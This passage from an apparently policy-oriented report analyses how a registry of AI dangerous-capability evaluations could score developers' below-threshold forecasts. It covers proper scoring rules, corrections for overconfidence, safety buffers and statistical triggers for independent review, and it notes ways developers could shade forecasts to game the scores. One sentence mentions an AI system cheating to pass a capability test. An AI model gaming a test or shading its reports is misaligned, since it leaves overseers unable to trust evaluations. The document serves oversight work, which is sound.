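A registry could instead give an unsettled entry the average of its two possible scores, weighted by the estimated chance that the model meets the threshold. Raghu and colleagues prove that this is proper if the estimate is right. For a registry the argument is circular, because the estimate would have to come from someone who knows the answer better than the developer does. Otherwise the registry would reward developers for agreeing with the estimator.

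It is safer to leave unsettled entries out of the average and randomly choose which calls to re-test. If the registry re-tests half of the difficult calls and a tenth of the easy ones, it should count each re-tested difficult call twice and each re-tested easy call ten times, so that the average represents the whole record.

Survival analysis, the statistical study of how long events take to happen, can use some of the discarded information. The developer would state the chance of refutation by each date in the window. The score would depend on the probability the developer gave to the date of refutation or, if follow-up ends first, to the call lasting at least until then. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) explains the principle as cutting off the forecast at the same point as the data and scoring only what remains.

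Suppose a developer gives a 10 per cent chance of refutation within a year, spread evenly over time, and withdraws the model after six months without a refutation. The forecast implied a 95 per cent chance of that result, so the log score is −ln(0.95) = 0.051. A full year without refutation would have scored 0.105. The shorter test adds less to the developer's total but provides less evidence that the forecast was good.

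This method needs two conditions that a registry may not meet. First, someone has to be looking for the ability throughout the follow-up period, or the dates will only reflect when testers became interested. Second, the end of follow-up must be independent of when the ability would be found, once known features of the case are taken into account. Jonkers and colleagues prove that their scores are proper under this second condition. A developer that withdraws the models it is most worried about breaks it.

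Researchers have found several popular survival scores to be improper. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the survival version of the Brier score can fail when the chance of losing track of a case depends on its features. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) proves that a version of the log score is strictly proper. But *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) shows that both kinds of score can fail when follow-up is limited or some cases will never have the event. In a registry, cases that never have the event would be normal, because most below-threshold calls are presumably right and will never be refuted.

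Results from Jonkers and colleagues suggest that the problem can be avoided by scoring only the part of the forecast that follow-up could have checked. In simulations by Zobolas and colleagues, the log version also continued to separate good models from bad ones. But they recommend at least 50 to 100 cases, more than most developers will have for years. Survival scoring is worth using only if the registry re-tests repeatedly on fixed dates. For a single re-test, the yes-or-no score is simpler and loses nothing.

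### Mistaken verdicts

A proper rule rewards honest forecasts of the verdict that the scorer will record. If scorers sometimes make mistakes, that verdict can differ from what the developer was asked to forecast, which is whether its model meets the threshold. Suppose 2 per cent of verdicts are wrong in each direction. A developer who believes there is a 1 per cent chance that its model meets the threshold should expect a recorded refutation about 3 per cent of the time, so 3 per cent is its best answer under either rule.

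The log score makes the temptation stronger. Reporting an honest 1 per cent would worsen the developer's log score by 0.013 on average, about a quarter of the score it would expect if no verdicts were wrong. The equivalent Brier penalty is 0.0004, or about 4 per cent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple case in which true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If 5 per cent of the verdicts are wrong, a forecaster gets a better log score by raising every estimate below about 9 per cent to that level and lowering every estimate above 91 per cent. Such an error rate is realistic, since the paper cites 1 to 5 per cent for questions settled with an automated search tool.

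A re-test that misses real abilities causes the opposite distortion. If re-testers find only four-fifths of the abilities that exist, a developer who believes a call has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong gets the best expected score by writing 8 per cent. The registry can correct for this if it has measured the detection rate with planted abilities. For each refuted call, it multiplies the usual score by 1.25 and subtracts a quarter of the score the call would have received had it stood. Calls that stand keep their usual score. The honest forecast then earns the best score on average, provided that the detection rate is accurate and roughly the same for all models.

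In a small record, a single wrong verdict can change which evaluator scores better, and no correction can fix that. If one of the 3 refutations among the 20 calls turned out to be a case of cheating, the evaluator who always said 5 per cent would overtake the one who always said 20, with a Brier score of 0.0925 against 0.100 and a log score of 0.346 against 0.362. This is another reason to repeat every refutation before scoring it.

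### Rankings and other rewards

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts from people who want the best expected score. A forecaster who wants to come first may do better by exaggerating, especially when the outcomes depend on a shared cause. Paleka and colleagues give the example of coins that are all biased in the same unknown direction. A forecaster who honestly says 50 per cent for every coin finishes second whichever way the bias goes, behind whoever bet on the right direction.

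Capability calls could easily have a shared cause, such as whether larger computing budgets reveal hidden abilities in most models. Suppose there is an even chance that 5 per cent or 25 per cent of all calls will be refuted. The honest forecast for each is 15 per cent. These are the expected Brier scores for three developers:

| Forecast for every call | If 5% are refuted | If 25% are refuted | Average |
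|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.2275 | 0.1375 |
| 15% | 0.0575 | 0.1975 | 0.1275 |
| 25% | 0.0875 | 0.1875 | 0.1375 |

The honest developer has the best average but never the best score of the year, so a league table with a prize for first place would reward the two gamblers. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a real forecasting contest in 2022, who deliberately chose answers to maximise the chance of winning.

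Ranking developers by score would be misleading even if nobody gamed it, because they make calls about different models. Someone who always correctly quotes the base rate expects a Brier score of 0.02 where 2 per cent of calls are wrong and 0.1275 where 15 per cent are, though their skill is the same. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same cases. The usual remedy is a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast such as the base rate, but they note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. With the Brier skill score, the advantage of reporting a probability other than the one you believe fades only as the number of forecasts grows.

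A registry could instead ask several outside forecasters for a probability on each entry and publish the difference between their score and the developer's. Everyone would then be answering the same question. Developers have private test results, so one that regularly scores worse than outsiders has either misread its own evidence or misreported what it believes.

The score is also a weak incentive compared with a product launch. A developer that believes the probability is 20 per cent but reports 5 per cent worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0225. A company would not worry about that if an honest answer meant months of work on safeguards. Scoring the sealed estimates of individual evaluators would help, because they have less to gain from the release and their names need not be public. It would not help much if their managers asked to see the estimates first.

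### How much calibration is worth

Calibration is easy to understand but flawed as a headline figure, because anyone who knows the base rate can achieve it. In the 20-call record, always saying 15 per cent gives perfect calibration but no information about any particular model. Once a registry publishes its base rate, a developer could use that number as its forecast for every model.

Scoring calibration alone can even penalise a useful forecaster. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each a 1 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 per cent to each of five favourites and about half a per cent to everyone else. One of the five is elected, so 20 per cent of the forecaster's 10 per cent predictions come true, and the forecaster looks badly calibrated despite having correctly favoured a small group.

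Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, cite a stronger result from 1998, that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration in the long run whatever the outcomes. The method needs only a record of past forecasts and results, so long-run calibration does not prove that someone understands AI models.

Calibration still has some value. Foster and Hart prove that it is equivalent to having no regret under every bounded loss function. In the long run, someone who acts on calibrated forecasts could not have done better by consistently treating a "10 per cent" as some other number. A government that relies on a developer's probabilities to decide about safeguards needs that assurance. It also needs resolution, because a forecast that never changes leads to the same decision for every model.

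### A recommended combination

Paleka and colleagues advise reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together, since each has different faults. That is a good starting point for a registry, but the registry should name one main score in advance so that developers cannot pick their favourite afterwards.

The best main score for below-threshold calls is the Brier score plus the average loss at cut-offs from 1 to 10 per cent. It is strictly proper, and the loss on a single refuted call never exceeds 2, so one mistaken verdict distorts the score less than it would under the log score. It also distinguishes between low probabilities more sharply than the Brier score alone. A refuted forecast of 1 per cent has a loss of 1.93 and a refuted forecast of 5 per cent has a loss of 1.42, compared with 0.98 and 0.90 under the Brier score. For the 20-call record, the evaluator who always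 said 5 per cent scores 0.226 and the one who always said 20 per cent scores 0.177.

The registry should publish the log score alongside the main score, with 1 per cent as the lowest permitted forecast so that no call can score worse than 4.6. If the log score looks much worse than the main score, readers will know that the developer was almost certain about something that turned out to be false. The registry should also publish reliability and resolution, with the number of calls in each group. Numerical forecasts should have a separate quantile score or CRPS, since hours and probabilities cannot sensibly be averaged. Only entries with a confirmed verdict from a random re-test should count.

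The main score's extra weight depends on a judgement about how much worse a catastrophe is than unnecessary safeguards. Someone who thinks it is 10,000 times worse has a cut-off of 0.01 per cent, where the score has almost no weight and the registry accepts no forecasts. Accepting forecasts that low would not help much, because it would take tens of thousands of settled calls to tell 0.01 per cent from zero.

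Leaving out unsettled entries discards most of the record, so a developer with 20 calls a year might have only four or five to score. There would also be no league table, although a simple ranking would attract more attention and put more pressure on developers. Readers could learn little even from a developer's own total in the first few years. Whether three refutations in 20 should alarm anyone is a separate question that can't be settled with any of these scoring formulas.

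## How should the record change later error bars?

Three refutations in 20 calls are a reason to raise the estimated chance that the next call is wrong. How far to raise it depends on what people believed before they saw the record. A registry can also use past re-tests to correct the interval an evaluator puts around a score.

### Updating the chance of a wrong call

Bayesian updating starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible error rate seemed before the results came in. The beta distribution is a convenient prior for a rate. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 9) has a mean of 10 per cent and carries as much weight as 10 imaginary calls, one of them refuted.

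Each real refutation adds 1 to a, and each call that stands adds 1 to b:

Beta(1 + 3, 9 + 17) = Beta(4, 26), with a mean of 4/30 = 13.3 per cent

The result lies between the prior's 10 per cent and the observed 15, and nearer the latter because 20 real calls outweigh 10 imaginary ones. It is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is between about 4 and 27 per cent. Other priors give other answers:

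| Prior | Prior mean | Imaginary calls | Mean after 3 refutations in 20 | Mean after 30 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 2 | 18.2% | 15.3% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 10 | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| Beta(5, 45) | 10% | 50 | 11.4% | 14.0% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 20 | 10.0% | 14.1% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 100 | 3.3% | 10.3% |

The choice of prior matters a great deal with 20 calls but hardly at all with 200, except for someone who began almost certain that calls are never wrong. The published evidence on elicitation gaps is too thin to settle the choice, so the registry should choose a prior before the first result and show the answer under two or three others. Beta(1, 99) would be hard to defend because it carries the weight of 100 settled calls that nobody has made.

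The 13.3 per cent applies to an average call, so a registry should not simply replace every new forecast with it. Suppose the evaluator had written 5 per cent for all 20 calls. The odds are 1 to 19 at 5 per cent and 4 to 26 at 13.3 per cent, which is 2.9 times as high. Multiplying the odds of the evaluator's next forecast by 2.9 turns 1 per cent into 2.9, 3 per cent into 8.3, and 20 per cent into 42. If safeguards are worth adding above a 5 per cent chance of danger, the developer would skip them at the original forecast of 3 per cent but add them at the corrected 8.3 per cent. The weakness of this method is that it uses the same multiplier for every forecast, when an evaluator that has only ever written 5 per cent may be further off, or less far off, when it writes 1 per cent.

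### Widening the interval around a score

In an invented example, an evaluator measures a model's time horizon at 4 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 8 hours. The threshold is 12 hours, so the model appears to be safely below it. But the registry has five earlier measurements by the same evaluator that other testers later repeated with better elicitation, and the ratios of the new results to the old were 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.5.

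The calculation uses logarithms, so that a doubling and a halving count equally:

Mean of the logs = 0.328, so the typical ratio is e^0.328 = 1.39

Standard deviation of the logs = 0.391

Half-width of the interval = 2.78 × 0.391 × √(1 + 1/5) = 1.19, a factor of e^1.19 = 3.3

The 2.78 is the usual multiplier for a 95 per cent range with only five observations, and the square root allows for error in the average. The corrected estimate is 4 × 1.39 = 5.6 hours, and this upward shift is right if better elicitation usually raises scores. Dividing and multiplying the corrected estimate by 3.3 gives an interval from 1.7 to 18 hours for what a re-test would find. The evaluator should not add its original interval to this one, because the scatter of the ratios already includes the ordinary noise of the earlier tests.

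The chance that the time horizon exceeds 12 hours is about 0.1 per cent on the original interval and about 7 per cent on the corrected one. The correction also makes another test more valuable. With the earlier costs of 1 unit for adding safeguards and 20 for releasing a dangerous model without them, a perfect re-test would save the developer an average of 0.02 units at 0.1 per cent and 0.93 at 7 per cent. The saving is larger at 7 per cent because the developer would otherwise add safeguards that are probably unnecessary. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) shows that overconfidence makes people undervalue new information in many risk problems, but it also constructs a case where overconfidence has the opposite effect.

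With only five ratios, removing the ratio of 2.5 would lower the upper end of the interval from 18 hours to 11, below the threshold. Fifty ratios with the same average and spread would give an interval from 2.5 to 12 hours, so much of the extra width is there because the record is so short.

### Overconfidence in other fields

Physicists have the longest record of this kind. In 1986 Henrion and Fischhoff compared old measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, with later, more precise ones. If the old error bars had been right, about 2 per cent of the new results would have fallen more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old. Hammitt and Shlyakhter put the actual share at about 10 to 40 per cent. People who give 98 per cent ranges for checkable facts typically miss the true value 20 to 45 per cent of the time.

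Some experts do much better, such as weather forecasters, who are well calibrated on rain and daily temperatures. Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute this to making many similar forecasts and getting quick feedback. People who assess dangerous capabilities lack both the repetition and the quick feedback.

*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) uses past errors to correct later error bars. It divides each past error by the standard deviation that the original researchers reported. For example, the electron mass accepted in 1961 differed from the value accepted in 1990 by 3.3 of the standard deviations reported in 1961. Across three sets of nuclear and particle measurements, with 340 pairs of old and new values in total, 15 to 30 per cent of the errors exceeded two standard deviations, compared with the 5 per cent that a normal distribution predicts. About 5 per cent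 exceeded four standard deviations, roughly 700 times the predicted share.

These errors included too many very large ones for a wider normal curve to fit. Shlyakhter therefore assumed that the true standard deviation is some multiple of the reported one, never less than 1, and that the multiple varies from case to case. A single number, u, sets how large the multiple tends to be. A u of about 1 fitted physical measurements, and it widens a 95 per cent interval from 1.96 standard deviations on each side to about 3.8. A u of about 3 fitted forecasts of population and energy use, and by Shlyakhter's approximate formula it widens the interval to about 8.

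For the 4-hour measurement, a u of 1 would widen the 2-to-8-hour interval to about 1 to 15 hours. A u of 3 would widen it to between 14 minutes and 70 hours, which is too wide to guide a decision. A test score is more like a physical measurement than an energy forecast, but a projection such as METR's bound for April 2026 is not. Shlyakhter says the available data are usually only partly relevant and advises choosing the set that most resembles the case. The figures may be too low, since the analysis left out errors of ten standard deviations or more.

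A correction can also treat the two ends of a range differently. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) does this with data from a study in which experts estimated how many tracked objects entered orbit in each of 26 years. One expert's 90 per cent ranges missed the true number 18 times, when two or three misses would have been normal. The paper's model uses such a record to estimate three multipliers, for the expert's middle estimate and for the distances from it to the lower and upper ends. This expert's middle estimates were about two and a half times too high, and the upper distances were about an eighth of what they should have been. For the following year, the expert gave a middle estimate of 712 and a range of 572 to 865. The corrected middle estimate was 335, with a range of 2 to 1,490.

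A correction that drastic accurately reflects the expert's record but leaves little of the expert's opinion. For capability tests, the separate upper multiplier is the useful part, because whether a below-threshold call is safe depends on the upper end of the error bar.

### Partial pooling

Most evaluators will have only a handful of settled calls for years. If the registry judges each evaluator on its own record alone, one with no refutations in five calls appears perfect and one with a single refutation in three appears terrible. Giving every evaluator the same average ignores real differences between them. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each evaluator's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when the evaluator's record is short.

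The arithmetic is the same as before, except that the prior comes from the other evaluators' results. Suppose the other evaluators average a 10 per cent error rate, and their rates differ enough that this average deserves the weight of 10 calls:

| Evaluator | Own record | Raw rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 5 | 0% | 1/15 = 6.7% |
| B | 1 of 3 | 33% | 2/13 = 15.4% |
| C | 12 of 40 | 30% | 13/50 = 26.0% |

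The more alike evaluators are, the more weight the group average should get. With only three or four evaluators, nobody can measure how alike they are, so the registry would have to choose a weight and show how the results change under other weights.

Clemen and Lichtendahl pooled the records of all seven experts in the space study, and could then correct estimates from a new expert with no record. If that expert gave a middle estimate of 450 and a range of 400 to 500, the correction would lower the middle estimate to 417 and widen the range to 38 to 1,202. A registry could correct an evaluator's first entry in the same way.

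A registry can also pool error rates across hazards. Suppose the overall error rate is 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. If one evaluator's odds of error are 1.5 times the average and the odds for cyberattack calls are twice the average, the estimated odds for that evaluator's cyberattack calls are 3 to 9, a 25 per cent error rate, even if it has never made one. This assumes that an evaluator's weaknesses carry over from one hazard to another, which they may not. Cyberattack calls are also easier to re-test, so they will dominate any early record. Using them to correct biology calls would be mostly guesswork, and a registry should give the resulting estimate little weight.

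Pooling also makes poor evaluators look better and good ones look worse until their records grow. This is acceptable for setting error bars, where the aim is the best estimate, but it would be unfair in a published judgement of an evaluator, which should show the raw counts.

### Weighting experts by their past performance

When several evaluators assess the same model, the registry could correct each forecast or give more weight to evaluators with better records. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the best-known method for weighting experts by their performance. Experts give ranges for the quantity of interest and for several test questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst scores each expert on statistical accuracy, which is how probable misses like theirs would be if their ranges were right, and on how narrow the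 ranges are. The analyst then multiplies the two scores to set the expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared these weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Cooke's method did better in 32 of them when tested on the questions used to set the weights. That test favours the method because its weights were fitted to those answers. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, had asked whether the advantage holds on new questions and whether the method rewards experts for honest answers. In a preliminary check, Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two larger checks by Lin and Cheng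 had conflicting results.

Colson and Cooke argue that removing one question at a time is biased against the method. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of heads and another gives it 20 per cent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight and together give heads a 50 per cent chance. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so together they give the removed tail a 32 per cent chance. Removing a head causes the same error in the other direction.

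They instead used 80 per cent of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Cooke's method won in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) added more studies, and the method won in 42 of 49. Cooke invented the method and took part in both analyses, but the result is too lopsided to be due to chance. Cooke and colleagues also shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel. Differences between experts were much smaller in the shuffled panels than in the real ones, which is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better.

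The advantage is mainly narrower ranges, though. On new questions, the average accuracy score was 0.43 with Cooke's weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5. Engineers may accept slightly less accuracy for much narrower ranges. Someone deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards should be more reluctant, because a range that is too narrow can hide the danger. A reasonable compromise is to drop evaluators whose records are plainly bad and weight the others equally. In the 33 studies, the best expert's accuracy score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's.

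Test questions would also give a registry something to score in its first year. The 33 studies used between 7 and 17 questions each. A custodian could ask evaluators for ranges on ten tests it is about to run, much as Chan proposed for developers. If seven of the ten scores fall outside an evaluator's 90 per cent ranges, that is a good reason to widen its other ranges too, even though predicting test scores is a different skill from judging danger.

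### When old errors no longer apply

All these corrections assume that the next error will resemble earlier ones. AI evaluators can reasonably object that it won't. If a team has since given its models the tools they lacked, its old errors should not affect its error bars indefinitely.

One answer is to give older calls less weight. Suppose 12 of the 20 calls, including all 3 refuted ones, are two years old, and the other 8 are recent and stood. If a call's weight halves every year, the old calls count as 3, with 0.75 of a refutation. Beta(1, 9) then becomes Beta(1.75, 19.25), with a mean of 8.3 per cent instead of 13.3. The drawback is that the record now counts as 11 calls instead of 20. The registry has to fix the rate of decay in advance, or developers could respond to each refutation by claiming that their methods have changed and older calls should count for less.

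Some evidence also suggests that overconfidence can persist after methods improve. Shlyakhter compared American energy forecasts for 1990 made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The 1987 forecasts were somewhat more accurate, but the forecasters had narrowed their ranges, so the errors relative to the stated uncertainty were about the same. An evaluator with better tools may likewise become more confident as quickly as it becomes more accurate. This is weak evidence about AI, because it covers only one country's energy forecasts over four years, and AI methods change much faster. Still, it suggests that a registry should track errors relative to stated uncertainty as well as their absolute size.

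A new method whose results have not been re-tested should get wider error bars than an old one with a good record, even if the new method is probably better. Rapid change is therefore a reason to be less certain about the latest determinations, not a reason to return to the evaluator's uncorrected figure.

### Correcting the same error twice

An evaluator that reads its own record may correct itself. Suppose it used to write 5 per cent when the true rate was about 13, and now writes 13. If the registry still multiplies the odds by 2.9, it will publish 31 per cent, which is less accurate than the figure it published before the evaluator improved.

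Evaluators may also try to offset the correction. An evaluator whose real estimate is 5 per cent, and who knows the multiplier, could submit 1.8 per cent so that the published figure comes out at 5. The registry would then see even more overconfidence and raise the multiplier. Clemen and Lichtendahl report that the statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1971 that an analyst and an expert who suspects such adjustments may be "on the escalator to perdition". They have no strong counterargument but believe that most experts would rather be well calibrated.

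Shlyakhter advises people to estimate the uncertainty by their standard method first, then apply the safety factor as a separate, clearly stated step that anyone can reverse. Where possible, the experts should apply it themselves. A registry could follow this by publishing the evaluator's own number beside the corrected one and scoring only the evaluator's own, so that shading it would not improve the evaluator's score. Each entry should also state whether the evaluator has already allowed for its past errors, and by how much. The safety factor should be based mainly on calls made after the evaluator last saw its results, and it should shrink towards 1 as those calls prove well calibrated.

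When safeguards depend on the corrected number, the temptation to skew it remains, and an outsider's forecast is a better check than a more sophisticated formula.

### Safety buffers

Developers already allow for error by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, hold that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice, lists "appropriate safety margins", a phrase that gives no size. The buffers in use take quite different forms:

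| Practice | Form of the buffer | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's virology test for Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A band between the score that rules the danger out and the score that rules it in | 30 points, from 50 to 80 per cent |
| METR's forecast for OpenAI's models | A gap between the worst case and a level METR still considered too low to be dangerous | 13 hours 25 minutes against 20 hours, a factor of 1.5 |
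| Precautionary calls by OpenAI and Anthropic | Stronger safeguards when the developer cannot rule the danger out | Not stated |

The factor of 1.5 is applied to a forecast that was already cautious, so the margin is larger than it looks. A precautionary call can add an even larger margin or almost none, depending on how much doubt the developer needs before it says it cannot rule something out. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether any of these margins is large enough, because companies say little about how much risk they accept. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25 per cent on defining that level.

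A developer could use a record of re-tests to justify the size of its buffer. With the five invented ratios, there is a 95 per cent chance that a re-test would find no more than about 3.5 times the original measurement. A developer that accepts a 5 per cent risk of missing a 12-hour threshold should therefore start adding safeguards at 12/3.5, or about 3.5 hours. The model measured at 4 hours is already inside the buffer. A longer record with less scatter would let the developer start adding safeguards at a higher measurement, which gives it a commercial reason to welcome re-tests. Particle physicists similarly began to require five standard deviations for a discovery after too many weaker results had failed to hold up.

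The buffer and the widened interval allow for the same error, so a developer should use only one. If it used both, comparing the upper end of the corrected interval (18 hours) with the lowered line (3.5 hours), it would treat nearly every model as dangerous.

### Gaps in the tests themselves

Past ratios cannot correct for a danger that no test covers. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They place all dangers on one scale of severity, y, and assume that the evaluator's estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects. The estimate is a lower bound, because a test for a level above the AI system's true one, y_t, always comes back negative. Tests cover some levels better than others, and r(y) is their sensitivity at each level. The chance that the estimate is no higher than ŷ is then

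F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), for u from ŷ to y_t

This is the chance that every test between ŷ and the true level misses. The bias is the average estimate minus the true level, so it is negative whenever tests can miss.

Suppose the true level is 10, the threshold is 8 and r is 0.5 throughout. The chance of detecting that the system has crossed the threshold is 1 − exp(−0.5 × 2), or 63 per cent, and the estimate is too low by 2.0 on average. If the evaluator has no tests above level 9, the chance of detection falls to 39 per cent and the average shortfall rises to 3.0. If a later system reaches level 12 and nobody has written new tests, the chance stays at 39 per cent but the average shortfall rises to 5.0.

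A registry that based its correction on the first system would add back 2 points to an estimate that was now 5 points too low. Error bars based on old re-tests are therefore least reliable when a new model goes beyond the range of the existing tests, which is also when people most need them. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting new investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for much more severe dangers, so that progress remains visible and a large jump does not go unnoticed for long.

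The model is simpler than real testing. It puts capabilities on a single scale, which real capabilities do not fit, and it excludes the possibility that a system cheats to pass a test for something it cannot do. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that the sensitivity of tests is hard to measure. Re-tests with planted abilities would measure it, at least for the levels of danger that people know how to plant.

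## When should a poor record bring in independent reviewers?

Correcting an evaluator's error bars still means relying on that evaluator's own tests. If enough of its past determinations have proved wrong, independent reviewers should examine the next one before the developer acts on it. The registry should set the threshold in advance, because a developer waiting to release a product can always argue that its latest mistake was unusual.

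### Counting refutations

The simplest trigger counts the refuted calls among an evaluator's last 20 settled ones. If each call has a chance q of being refuted, independently of the others, then

P(k or more refutations) = Σ C(20, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(20 − j), for j from k to 20

C(20, j) is the number of ways to pick j calls out of 20. Suppose two evaluators both claim that 5 per cent of their calls are wrong. The claim is true for one, but the other is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

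| Review after | False alarm (true rate 5%) | Review happens (true rate 20%) | Miss (true rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more refutations | 26% | 93% | 7% |
| 3 or more | 7.5% | 79% | 21% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 59% | 41% |

Waiting for a fourth refutation before bringing in reviewers nearly eliminates false alarms, where the evaluator is as good as it claims. But it doubles the misses, where a poor evaluator goes on clearing models unchecked.

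Whether to call in reviewers after 3 refutations or 4 depends on how common poor evaluators are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one evaluator in ten is poor, 54 per cent of the reviews that follow 3 refutations will be of poor evaluators, compared with 80 per cent of those that follow 4. Nearly half the reviews triggered by 3 refutations would therefore be unnecessary. But an unnecessary review takes up some weeks of experts' time, while failing to review a poor evaluator could leave a dangerous model without safeguards, so 3 is the better trigger unless reviewers are very scarce.

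In practice, the triggers would perform worse than the table suggests. If re-testers find only four-fifths of the abilities that exist, a true error rate of 20 per cent appears as 16 per cent, and the 4-refutation trigger catches the poor evaluator only 40 per cent of the time. With ten evaluators whose true error rate is the 5 per cent they claim, there is a 54 per cent chance that at least one reaches 3 refutations by chance. A developer with four or five settled calls a year would also need at least four years to complete a set of 20, though three early refutations would bring in reviewers sooner.

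The trigger must also account for the chance of error the evaluator stated. An evaluator who gave a 20 per cent chance of error on each of 20 calls should have about 4 refuted, and a review prompted by those 4 would penalise an accurate estimate. The registry should compare the number of refutations with the sum of the stated probabilities, which is 4 for this evaluator and 1 for an evaluator who gave 5 per cent on each of 20 calls.

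### When calls fail together

The table assumes that one wrong call says nothing about the next. In practice an evaluator often uses the same agent software, computing budget and test questions for every model, so one weakness can spoil many calls at once. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the calls are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. For estimating an error rate, n equally correlated calls carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

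n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 calls and a correlation of 0.2, the result is 20/4.8, or about 4. Collecting more calls of the same kind barely helps, since the result never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 5 here. An evaluator learns more about its error rate from re-tests of a few calls that it made with different methods.

Correlation between errors makes both false alarms and missed poor evaluators more common, because errors cluster in some years and are rare in others. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated outcomes, a correlation of 0.2 raises the false alarm rate of the 4-refutation trigger from 1.6 to about 10 per cent and lowers the chance of catching the evaluator with a 20 per cent error rate from 59 to 44 per cent.

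Nobody has enough settled calls to measure the correlation for AI evaluations. A registry can reduce the problem by grouping calls that share a method and a model family. For example, OpenAI made the same below-threshold call on three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. If one new tool overturned all three calls, the registry should count one refutation and record that it affected three models.

### Updating after every call

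If a registry checks the error count after every batch of 20 calls, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each check. An evaluator with a true error rate of 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a single batch, but a 32 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over five batches. Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, avoid this problem by accounting for repeated checks from the start.

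The registry keeps a running ratio that begins at 1. After each verdict, it multiplies the ratio by how much likelier that verdict would be if the true error rate were 20 per cent rather than 5:

Refuted call: × 0.20/0.05 = 4

Call that stands: × 0.80/0.95 = 0.84

A ratio of 20 or more triggers a review. If the calls are independent and the true rate is 5 per cent, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the record grows.

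Suppose Larkfield's 5th, 9th, 12th and 14th calls are refuted and the others stand:

| After call | Refutations so far | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 3 | 13.6 |
| 14 | 4 | 45.9 |

The review begins after the 14th call. In general, a third refutation triggers a review if it comes within the first 9 calls, a fourth within the first 18, and a fifth within the first 27. The test takes about 25 calls on average to detect an evaluator with a 20 per cent error rate, so it is no quicker than a simple count for moderately poor evaluators. It detects very poor ones much sooner, after about 8 calls when the true error rate is 40 per cent.

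The calculation needs a small change when an evaluator gives different probabilities for different calls. The registry can calculate how likely each verdict would be if the odds were 4.75 times what the evaluator stated, which is the step from 5 to 20 per cent. A refuted forecast of 1 per cent then multiplies the ratio by 4.6, and a refuted forecast of 20 per cent multiplies it by 2.7, so a refuted forecast moves an evaluator less towards a review if the evaluator stated more doubt.

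A long good record can delay a needed review. Twenty calls that stand bring the ratio down to 0.03. If the evaluator's methods then stop working, it would take five refutations in a row to bring in reviewers. The registry can prevent this by never letting the ratio fall below 1, but then the 1 in 20 limit no longer holds, and even a good evaluator will eventually face an undeserved review.

### Triggers that need no long record

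One refutation among 20 calls is weak evidence about an error rate, because an evaluator with a true error rate of 5 per cent has a 64 per cent chance of at least one. But it can reveal a specific fault that affects other calls. If Larkfield missed L4's ability because it tested without a public set of tools, and it tested its newest model the same way, the new call has the same weakness. A serious refutation should therefore bring in reviewers at once. A refutation could be serious because the threshold concerned mass casualties, because the public was already using the model without the stronger safeguards, or because the developer had put the chance of error at 1 per cent or less. The reviewers should examine every current call that used the same method.

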